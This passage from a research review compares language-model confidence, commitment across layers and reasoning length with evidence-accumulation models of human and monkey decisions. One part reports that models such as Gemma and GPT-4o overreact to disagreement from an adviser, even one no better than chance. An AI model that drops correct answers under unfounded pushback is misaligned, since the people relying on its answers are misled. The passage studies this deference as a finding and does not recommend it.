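A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were a genuine estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that log probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

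So the part of stated confidence that goes beyond log probability gives a user little or no information about whether an answer is correct. This part may represent commitment, but that is less certain. The result would be the same if the model used one noisy estimate of correctness for both the rating and the decision. The noise would then predict the decision without predicting the truth, just as someone who misreads a thermometer reports the wrong temperature and dresses for it.

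Kumaran found the same contrast inside Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, a probe predicted whether the model would later withhold it with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66, about as well as the model's stated confidence and log probabilities combined. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for withholding and 0.53 for correctness.

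We should expect some difference between the two, because the decision depends on the model's own processing, much of which is already complete at that point, while correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned. But the low figure for correctness matters for detecting guesses, because it suggests that this state contains little information about correctness beyond what the model's other confidence scores provide.

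The two studies are compatible if a second evaluation can be separate from the first without being more accurate. Both find that stated confidence contains information that log probability lacks, and that this information helps to predict what the model will do. It doesn't clearly help to predict whether the answer is true in either study.

Commitment alone can't explain one result in the error-detection study, the gain of 3.7 percentage points from the second answers. In Kumaran's later study, the models without reasoning had only multiple-choice questions, where they could weigh all the candidates before answering. In open questions, the answer is a new input, so rereading it may add more. This would explain why the second evaluation seems more useful in the error-detection study than in the later one, but the studies differ in other ways, and neither tests this explanation directly.

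### Using confidence to withhold an answer

Confidence can predict a decision without causing it. In their study of confidence and behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

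GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, declined 56.6% of the questions. The probability it gave its original choice, rescaled to match its accuracy, was by far the best predictor of which questions it declined. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Declining raised its accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer.

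To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with strong steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with equally strong steering towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

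That division depends on their measure of confidence, which was the change in the probability of the best real option minus the change in the probability of the option to decline. The model declines when declining is more probable than the best real option, so the measure nearly contains the outcome it is supposed to explain. They built the steering vector from the same kind of difference, so it may have pushed the model directly towards or away from the fifth option.

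The steering experiment in Kumaran's later study is less open to this objection. The steering vector came from states just after the answer, before the model was told it could withhold it, and excluded the part it shared with a similar vector for log probability. Adding the vector to Gemma 4 31B during the later decision still changed how often the model withheld its answer. Steering towards low confidence had the clearer effect, perhaps because the model rarely withheld answers without steering.

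In all four models, stated confidence also predicted which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for log probability. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than log probability did, so these models seem to act partly on a signal that is less accurate than another one available to them.

The models also don't use confidence as a probability. Researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold. According to a statistical model fitted to its behaviour, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer a question with 80% confidence when the threshold was 46%, though it should have answered. As with the withheld answers in the contrast task, confidence influenced which questions GPT-4o answered more reliably than how many it answered.

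### Changing an answer after advice

A model that gets new information after answering should revise its confidence by the right amount. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After Gemma's first answer, the researchers told it that a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed, or that the second model's answer was hidden. Half of the conditions showed Gemma its own first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

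This design can't be used with people, because they remember what they chose. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first choice was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was shown. Showing the choice also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this added no information about the city.

Gemma seems to have favoured its first answer because the text presented it as its own. Simple copying doesn't explain the preference, which disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible first answer to a different model. In another experiment, they showed Gemma a wrong answer as its own on an easy question about which of two numbers was even, and it switched 74.5% of the time.

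At the same time, Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should keep its answer. When its own choice was hidden, Gemma's average response to disagreement was 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule requires. A change of that size would reduce 80% to about 37% and reverse the decision. Its response to agreement was almost right, at 1.095 times the correct size.

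The clearest case is an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. Gemma still switched its answer more than half the time when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

People in the experiments by Rollwage and colleagues discounted evidence against a confident choice, whereas Gemma overreacted to disagreement. The tasks differed, however, because the people saw additional moving dots while Gemma only read another model's opinion. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make language models too deferential. But deference alone can't explain why Gemma tended to keep its first answer when that answer was shown to it as its own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the same tendency. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement, but the researchers couldn't test o1-preview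 for overreaction because they had no access to its logits.

A separate paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), supports the finding about a model's own answers. It reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating improved calibration by up to 26%, without further training.

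## Does evidence build gradually or does the model commit at one layer?

The drift diffusion model uses noise and a bound to explain people's choices and response times, but a forward pass has a fixed depth, no noise and no bound. A sceptic can therefore argue that "accumulation" is just another name for a calculation in several steps, since an adding machine also keeps a running total without accumulating evidence.

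The objection is even stronger if the answer appears in a single step. If that step happens at the same layer for easy and hard questions, its depth can't show whether the model knows the answer.

### One layer for easy and hard questions

*The Hard Decision Layer* reports that four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters commit to an answer at one layer. The researchers gave each model 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, with four options per question. They used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer and tracked the rank of the letter the model eventually chose. The average rank of this letter would be 2.5 if the order were random, and it is 1 once the letter ranks first on every question. The hard decision layer is the layer where this average falls most.

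The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, show how much the models differ:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank one layer earlier | Average rank at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
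| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The clearest case is Qwen, where an average rank of 1.01 at layer 25 means that at most one of the 100 questions still had a different letter ranked first. In Llama, the average of 1.52 means that at least 18 questions did, so "hard decision" is too strong a description there. The paper describes the accuracies before and after the jump in one place as those of neighbouring layers and in another as averages over all earlier and all later layers. The ranks don't have this problem, and in Qwen they show the same jump.

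The layer was the same on all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it was 23 instead of 18 in Llama and 33 instead of 32 in Granite. Further training of Qwen and Llama on similar questions did not change the layer, except on SuperGPQA in Llama, where it returned to 18. Offering three or five options instead of four did not change it either.

Committing at the same layer on every question is hard to reconcile with accumulating evidence to a bound. With a bound of 1, harder questions with a drift of 0.5 take almost twice as long to decide as easier ones with a drift of 2. If the easier questions settled at layer 13, the harder ones would settle at about layer 25.

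Removing the bound doesn't help much. If a pure guess between two options is a random walk over 36 layers, the lead changes for the last time before layer 9 in a third of guesses and after layer 27 in another third. Qwen got only 41% of the SuperGPQA questions right, so it must have guessed often, but at layer 25 its final answer already led on about 95 of the 100 questions.

### Single questions

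Averages over a dataset can hide differences between questions, so Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) recorded, for each question, the last layer at which the leading option changed. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens on five open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters and 11 multiple-choice datasets, some in several versions.

The average probability of the final answer rose abruptly at similar layers whether that answer was right or wrong, though wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Being wrong correlated positively with settling late in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset. Only 27 of these correlations exceeded 0.3, and the highest was 0.48. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance, so difficulty affects the timing, but much less than an accumulator with a bound would predict.

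The jump was also smaller on questions the model got wrong, because the final answer's probability stayed lower. So even a sudden commitment can produce a larger lead when the evidence is strong than when it is weak.

In two of the five models, the delay for wrong answers was significantly longer on datasets where the model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to adapt their processing as they become more competent. A simpler explanation is that when a model does little better than chance, most of its correct answers are lucky guesses, which should settle as late as the wrong answers.

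### Sudden ranks and smooth scores

An answer's rank can change abruptly even when the scores that determine it grow steadily. Suppose a model favours the letter A whatever the question, so A starts 1.7 logits ahead of each other letter. The right answer is B, and every layer adds 0.5 to B's logit.

| Layer | Support for B | B's lead over A | Probability of B against A | Rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
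| 1 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 23% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 33% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 45% | 2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 57% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 69% | 1 |

Every layer contributes the same amount, but the rank changes only between layers 3 and 4. If the right answers to 100 such questions were spread evenly over the four letters, accuracy would be 25% up to layer 3, because A would always lead, and 100% from layer 4. It would look as if the model made its decision at layer 4, even though that layer contributed no more than the others.

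Steady growth explains Qwen's results less easily. In the example, the eventual answer has an average rank of 1.75 just before the jump, whereas in Qwen it was 2.42, hardly better than a random order. Any support for the answer at layer 24 was too small to overcome the gaps between the letters, but one layer later it overcame nearly all of them. Steady growth also predicts that the answer takes the lead later on harder questions, where each layer adds less support. If each layer in the example added 0.25 instead of 0.5, B would take the lead at layer 7. Gradual growth is more plausible in Llama and Granite, where the ranks fell less sharply and accuracy kept rising.

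### Choosing an answer and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must work out which option is right and then find its letter. The lens at the answer position shows only the letters, so it may miss a choice the model has already made between the options themselves.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on school science questions to identify the winning option from the model's internal state. The probes could identify it in the middle layers just after the last option, before the request for an answer, but only in later layers at the answer position.

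The researchers then reassigned the letters without moving the options, so that the second option might be labelled D. The probe after the last option still predicted the chosen option's position in the list, but not its letter. In the late layers near the answer, the letter could be predicted but not the position. The hard decision layer could therefore be where attention brings in a choice made earlier in the text, which the model still has to match to a letter.

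Patching experiments complicate this explanation. When Wong and colleagues replaced the signal for the winner just after the last option, the model's letter hardly changed, but replacing it at the final token did change the letter. Another signal, at the line break after each option, represented whether that option was right. Replacing it restored between 38% and 87% of the original letter's advantage, but only when the researchers matched options by letter. Matching them by content had almost no effect or the opposite effect. So these early states influence the answer, but they don't simply store a finished choice that the model later converts to a letter.

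Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, gave a model the same question twice, with the right answer labelled A in one version and B in the other. They then used patching at the last position, where the model answers, copying the state from one run into the other one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was the first layer whose copied state switched the answer to a simple question about colours.

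However, a lens showed the largest rises in the chosen letter's score at layers 26 and 29. These came after the layer that determined the answer, so some of the later growth only amplified a choice already made. Layer 24 was also the main one on HellaSwag, a harder test of choosing how a passage continues, although layers 22 and 23 had a small effect there. This is causal evidence that the model commits fairly suddenly, at much the same depth on different tasks. But Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model guesses.

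Answer labels can change how a decision appears to develop across layers, even when the question requires the same knowledge. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the permitted letters only in late layers. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Qwen's accuracy on one dataset with ordinary letters rose from 31% to 70% at the jump and ended at 72%. With Roman numerals, it rose from 27% to 57% at the jump and ended at 77%, so much more of the improvement came afterwards.

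The step from option to letter also occurs in a much larger model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found attention heads that attend to the correct label and raise its score. Many of the small networks in the model's layers supply the information these heads use.

Most confabulated answers are free text, so they have no answer letter to track across layers. When Qwen3-4B wrote out solutions to maths problems, the token it eventually chose also tended to become the top-ranked token around layer 25, but the pattern was less pronounced. The evidence that the model commits at one layer in open-ended answers is therefore still preliminary.

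### Confidence after the choice

Some models' confidence keeps changing after their accuracy has stopped rising. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to track accuracy and calibration across the layers of Phi-2 on MMLU exam questions. Accuracy stayed near chance until layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 because the model had become overconfident, then fell in the last few layers. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed similar trends.

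This is a little like a person having second thoughts after answering. In people, however, later evidence improves discrimination as well as calibration, whereas a model can reduce its calibration error just by becoming less confident about everything. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 4 logits on one two-option question and by 2 on another, giving confidences of 98% and 88%. Halving both leads lowers the confidences to 88% and 73%, but the model still chooses the same answers and is still more confident in the first.

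Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration at each layer, but not AUROC, so their results can't show whether the late layers separate right answers from wrong ones better than earlier layers do. Another of their experiments supports the simpler explanation. They averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the model's state and added a little of the resulting vector to the state on every question. This lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. Because the vector was the same for every question, it can't contain evidence about any particular answer, so it probably adjusts confidence in general. A vector derived from humanities questions also worked on other subjects, but the method did not work on Mistral or Llama 2.

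Some of the temporary overconfidence may also be an artefact of the logit lens. The pattern was clearest on tests of knowledge. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose gradually through the layers, which made a separate correction phase harder to identify. This gradual rise is evidence against the idea that the model commits suddenly on every kind of task.

### Ramps and steps in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about the monkey's lateral intraparietal area, where average firing ramps up before a choice about moving dots. An average can ramp up even if firing doesn't ramp up on any single trial. For example, if a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a random moment between 200 and 600 milliseconds, its average rate rises in a straight line over that period. By 300 milliseconds it has jumped on a quarter of trials, so the average is 15 spikes per second.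 By 400 milliseconds it has jumped on half, so the average is 20.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the spikes of 40 neurons. The firing rate drifts noisily towards a bound in the ramping model and jumps once, up or down, at a random time in the stepping model. The stepping model fitted 31 of the neurons better and also reproduced the variability between trials better. The direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than the number of spikes did.

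Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a comment on that article, objected that the comparison was unfair because the ramp had to start at a fixed time, while the step could happen at any time. The monkeys probably used only a short part of each display, perhaps 70 to 310 milliseconds out of 500 to 1,000. If this part began at a different moment on each trial, a real ramp would look like a step. The comment also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each counting for or against an answer. The size of the neurons' response to each shape depended on the shape's weight, and responses to later shapes did not shrink, as they would have if many neurons had already made their only jump.

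*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* described spiking more realistically in both the stepping and ramping models, and still found that stepping fitted more of the neurons. But Latimer and colleagues had already pointed out that single neurons could not settle the question, because the population as a whole can still ramp if each neuron steps at a different time within the same trial.

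Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once in monkeys, so they could follow one decision without averaging over trials. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare this to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of a single bird. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity wandered up and down on each trial, and the paths spread apart over time much as they would in a diffusion process. The sum also predicted the monkey's choice and response time. Its value after 550 milliseconds accounted for much of the predictive power of earlier values, as expected if the sum is a running total of the evidence.

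These recordings strongly support gradual accumulation in the population, although they come from Shadlen's own group and don't rule out steps in individual neurons. Other parts of the same decision also involve sudden events. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compared this area with the superior colliculus, which helps to trigger eye movements. Average activity in the two areas was similar, but single trials differed, with the colliculus producing a large burst that began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. Steinemann and colleagues interpret the final burst as the event that ends the decision.

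A language model could likewise compare the options gradually at one position in the text, then transfer the result to another position in a single step. As in the neural dispute, an average that changes smoothly across layers doesn't establish gradual accumulation, because sudden commitments at different depths would also produce it. A sharp jump in the average is more informative, since steps at scattered layers would blur it, but only if the researchers average the scores themselves rather than ranks or accuracy.

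### How to tell the difference in a model

For each question, researchers could measure what share of the final lead comes from the layer that contributes most. In the five-layer example, each layer supplies 20% of B's total gain. If the model committed suddenly, one layer would supply nearly all of it. Even a random walk has a largest step, so researchers would need to compare the measured share with the share in simulated accumulators.

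They also need a finer measure of difficulty than whether the answer was right. The contrast task that Kumaran and colleagues used to test the final logits would provide one, because the researcher sets the strength of the evidence. The three possibilities then predict different results:

| | Build-up to a bound | Build-up without a bound | Commitment at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer settles | Later on hard trials | Later and more variable on hard trials | The same on all trials |
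| Lead when the answer settles | The same on all trials | Close to zero, then growing | Can be smaller on hard trials |
| Contribution of the largest layer | Small | Small | Most of the final lead |

Causal experiments could test whether the growing score is the evidence the model uses. A researcher could copy the state from a trial with strong evidence into one with weak evidence, one layer at a time. If evidence builds gradually, copying the state at each later layer should increase the final lead a little more. If the model commits at one layer, the effect should jump from almost nothing to its full size at that layer. The researcher would have to repeat this at the positions of the options as well as at the answer, and include questions on which the model guesses. Otherwise, a sudden transfer of the answer's letter between positions could be mistaken for a sudden decision.

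## Do depth and reasoning length behave like human response time?

Accumulation to a bound makes three predictions about response time: weaker evidence leads to slower answers, a stricter bound makes answers slower but more accurate, and among equally difficult questions, slower answers are less likely to be correct. The third prediction holds only if the drift varies from one attempt to the next, as in Ratcliff's version of the model.

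The layer at which a language model's answer settles and the number of reasoning tokens it writes might both follow the same rules as human response time.

### Weaker evidence in content moderation

Trace length rises with human response time, but mostly on puzzles where harder problems also have more steps. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) used a task with no correct answer and set its difficulty in advance. Six reasoning models and 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice was easy when only one post contained a racist slur, and harder when both contained the same slur, because people and models then had to rely on other details.

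People took about 31% longer when the slurs were the same. The models' reasoning traces were longer too, by 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the low end and 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B at the high end. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, human time and trace length correlated at 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions they correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19, so trace length accounted for less than 4% of the variance in human time.

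Reasoning length therefore passes the first test on average. But summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned replies and likes more often when the slurs were the same, so the extra tokens may come from considering more features of the posts rather than from weaker evidence about the same features.

### Counting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, varied the amount of evidence and its strength separately. A model sees one letter per turn of a conversation and has to decide which of two target letters, such as E and H, appeared more often. It should ignore all other letters. A running total solves the task:

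z(i) = z(i − 1) + x(i)

Here x is +1 for an E, −1 for an H and 0 for any other letter, and the sign of the final total gives the answer.

The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Coherence is the difference between these two counts divided by their total, here 0.10. The researchers varied it from 0.05 (21 against 19) to 0.20 (24 against 16). They also used sequences of 20 and 60 letters, and added distractors in one condition. Seven models each saw 200 sequences per condition. The largest had 276 billion parameters, but none used more than 12 billion for any one token.

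The researchers filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to each letter before the last. After the last letter, the model answered either directly or after reasoning. They scored each answer by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Lower scores are better, and giving both letters 50% scores 0.69.

Direct answers scored close to 0.69 on average, and worse than 0.69 in all but the two conditions with the highest coherence. They also got worse as sequences grew longer and the winning letter's lead grew from two to six, whereas a noisy accumulator should improve with more time.

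To find out which letters influenced the answer, the researchers fitted a regression for each model and condition:

y = b + w(1)x(1) + … + w(40)x(40) + error

The outcome y is the final logit difference between the two target letters, and w(i) is the weight of the letter at position i. The fitted weights minimise the squared errors plus the sum of the squared weights. This second term is a penalty that keeps the 40 weights from fitting chance patterns in the 200 sequences. If a model counts correctly, all the weights are equal.

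In direct answers, the first letter had a small extra influence, most of the others had little, and the last few had a great deal. Weighting the letters this way gives poor results. With 22 letters of one kind and 18 of the other, a model that used only the last letter would be right 55% of the time, and one that counted only the last five would be right 60%.

A leaky accumulator, whose total fades as new evidence arrives, would also give more weight to the last letters. If the total fades with a time constant of ten letters, a letter 20 places from the end counts for only 14% as much as the last one. But Xue and colleagues point out that the same weights could arise if the model took in less from the early letters to begin with, and the regression can't distinguish these explanations.

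Reasoning made the weights nearly equal and improved the scores at every length and coherence. Yet just before answering, the models still directed most of their attention to the first and last letters of the sequence. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and used them to produce the final answer, so the running total seems to form in the text of the trace.

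The traces grew markedly longer with the number of letters in every model, but shortened only slightly as coherence rose and hardly changed with distractors. Reasoning length therefore appears to fail the first test here, but an exact counter would also gain little by stopping early. In a sequence of 40 target letters, the first letter to appear 21 times is certain to win. Someone who stopped there would read 39 letters on average at a coherence of 0.05 and 34 at 0.20, only 12% fewer.

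The experiment also fixed when the models had to decide, and the prompt told them how unequal the two letters would be. The experiment is therefore a better test of how models weigh evidence than of when they stop gathering it.

In a second experiment, the models could answer early. They played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without reasoning, and were told after each game whether they had been right. Over the games, their answers became more confident, with probability more concentrated on one reply, but they gave less probability to the correct letter. The weight of the last letter grew. The models stopped before the last letter in only about 12% of games. The conversation also grew longer with each game, which alone might have lowered the probability of the correct letter.

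Xue and colleagues did not run a matching experiment with people. They base their claim that humans do this kind of counting automatically on evidence from other tasks, and a person might well struggle to tell 22 letters from 18 without deliberately counting. They also did not test whether the models' internal states contain a running count that goes unused in direct answers. For some models the two modes used different sampling settings, and for three models the researchers had scores only for the 20 most probable tokens. It is still unknown whether the strongest models have the same weakness.

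### Using the evidence better

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) includes data from 46 people, who each played 100 games. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the odd one out. Each red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the odd one out, rather than any given other button, by 1.8. Each green result multiplies those odds by 0.2.

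A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by misjudging the results. In eight models, switching from low to high reasoning effort reduced losses from misjudged results by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from poor button choices by only 3.0 points.

The researchers also fitted a model with a memory parameter, β, which corresponds to the letter weights in the counting task. At β = 0, every round counts equally. Early evidence fades when β is positive, and later evidence counts for less when it is negative. Extended reasoning usually moved β towards zero and made the final choice depend more sharply on the accumulated evidence.

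Both changes brought the models' strategies closer to those of people, but the mix of errors still differed. People lost 1.5 points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 by misjudging results. With extended reasoning, the models lost 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 by misjudging results, so they were worse than people at collecting evidence but better at using it.

In both the letter task and the final choice of the button game, the model had all the evidence before it began to reason. Reasoning raised accuracy by helping the model use that evidence better. In a drift diffusion model, this is closer to a higher drift rate or a smaller leak than to a higher bound.

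### When the answer stops changing

A reasoning trace can continue after the model's answer has stopped changing, so its length doesn't measure decision time alone. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced open-weight models to answer after every sentence of their traces. On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

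The average combines very different results across tasks. Qwen3-4B never changed its first answer on 98% of questions about which software tool to use and 59% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 19% of maths problems with numeric answers. "Decide early" is a fair description when the options are given in advance, but not when the model has to calculate the answer.

Datta and colleagues suggest that the text after the last change may be explanation, not decision-making. But an accumulator also keeps accumulating evidence after its last change of lead. With a drift of 1 and a bound of 1, about 41% of the total time falls between the last crossing of zero and reaching the bound, and with a bound of 2, about 56% does. In Qwen3-4B, between 36% and 65% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change, depending on the task. We can't tell from these shares alone whether that text is explanation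 or further accumulation, and the last change can be identified only in hindsight.

A program can still use the pattern to stop reasoning early. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when the current answer would be the final one. Stopping at that point saved about 500 tokens per question on multiple-choice and numeric problems and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. The probe adds a stopping bound from outside the model, much as early exit does across layers.

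At least one language model agent commits to its choices gradually. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers forced it to choose one of four moves at many points in each reasoning trace. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. Explicit statements of a choice, when they appeared, came a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled.

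Chance could also produce a median of 49%, because in a random walk of fixed length between two options, the last change of lead is equally likely to fall in either half of the walk.

Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence claiming that the second-best move was correct. This reversed the model's preference in every case where the leading move had a probability below 0.7, but in only 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. In an accumulator, the same piece of contrary evidence also reverses a small lead more easily than a large one. But the added sentence gave no reason for its claim, so the model may have been following an instruction more than weighing evidence. The model's reports about the grid were also hardly more accurate after it committed (83.0%) than before (82.8%), so new facts about the grid don't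 explain why it committed.

### Does more effort act like a higher bound?

Many reasoning models have a setting for effort or for the maximum number of reasoning tokens. Even if a model stays within a token limit, the limit is a deadline, not a bound on evidence.

Models don't always obey the limit either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested three limits and recorded how many reasoning tokens the models used on average:

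| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed requests to GPT-5.1 effectively turned all three limits into one level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its answers. Changing only the requested limit may therefore barely change how much a model reasons.

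Kraishan measured reasoning length by the actual number of tokens and tested whether longer reasoning weakens six decision biases, such as being drawn towards an irrelevant number. In 30 short scenarios, none of the four models became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. If a bias only moved the starting point towards one answer, raising the bounds should weaken it. For example, when the evidence favours neither answer, a decision-maker who starts at 0.5 gives the answer favoured by the bias 75% of the time with bounds at ±1, but 63% with bounds at ±2. Either these biases affect how the models weigh evidence, or longer traces don't act like higher bounds.

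Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changed the correlation between trace length and human response time. Across two GPT-OSS models and six tasks, the average correlation, on a transformed scale, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort between problems.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The Bayes factors favoured no effect by only about 2.4 to 1, short of the usual threshold of 3. The setting also barely changed the length of the traces, and made practically no difference in arithmetic. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the manipulation failed.

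Even a successful manipulation might leave the correlation unchanged. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 increases the mean decision time from 0.48 to 1.00 when the drift is 2, and from 0.92 to 3.05 when the drift is 0.5. The harder decisions still take longer, so both sets of times could correlate well with human times. A better test is whether the manipulation increases both length and accuracy.

Depth and reasoning length often behave like human response time. Across four benchmarks and eight models, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort often raised overall success but sometimes failed on tasks that lower effort had solved. Such losses are compatible with a higher bound when evidence is weak. At a drift of 0.2, doubling the bound from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 60% to 69%, but 12% of the answers that were right at the lower bound become wrong. The paper also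 reports that on simple tasks the models solved at every effort level, higher effort only increased the cost.

### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

A higher bound should raise confidence and accuracy together. Hiremath and Hiremath (*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, 2026) argue that longer reasoning can instead make a model overconfident, because it commits to an early hypothesis and then writes text that supports it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions under four different instructions, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work.

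Their results mostly point the other way. With direct answers, the model's average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 percentage points. With the longest reasoning, the model was still badly overconfident, but the gap shrank to about 25 points because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

The case for growing overconfidence rests on the expected calibration error, which rose from 0.044 with direct answers to 0.104 with brief reasoning, then fell to 0.015 with the longest reasoning. But the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 0.25 throughout, and the calibration error can't be smaller than that gap because it averages the absolute gaps in all the bins. The two sets of figures therefore can't both be right if they describe the same answers. Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable, and uncertain answers may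 have been more likely to drop out. It's still plausible that reasoning can lead a model into error, but this experiment offers little support for that idea.

### Diminishing returns of early exit

If easy predictions settled many layers before hard ones, stopping early should save a lot of computation. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated the most it could save. They gave their program the final logits in advance, and it stopped at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to them. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

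| Model | Layers skipped on exam questions (MMLU) | Layers skipped on school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, saves one layer for every 17 tokens on exam questions. Most of the newer models in the table save much less than Llama2-7B, though GPT-OSS-20B is a clear exception. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to better training, which leaves fewer redundant layers. The middle layers of Pythia-12B, whose developers released versions from different stages of training, became less similar to the last layer as training went on.

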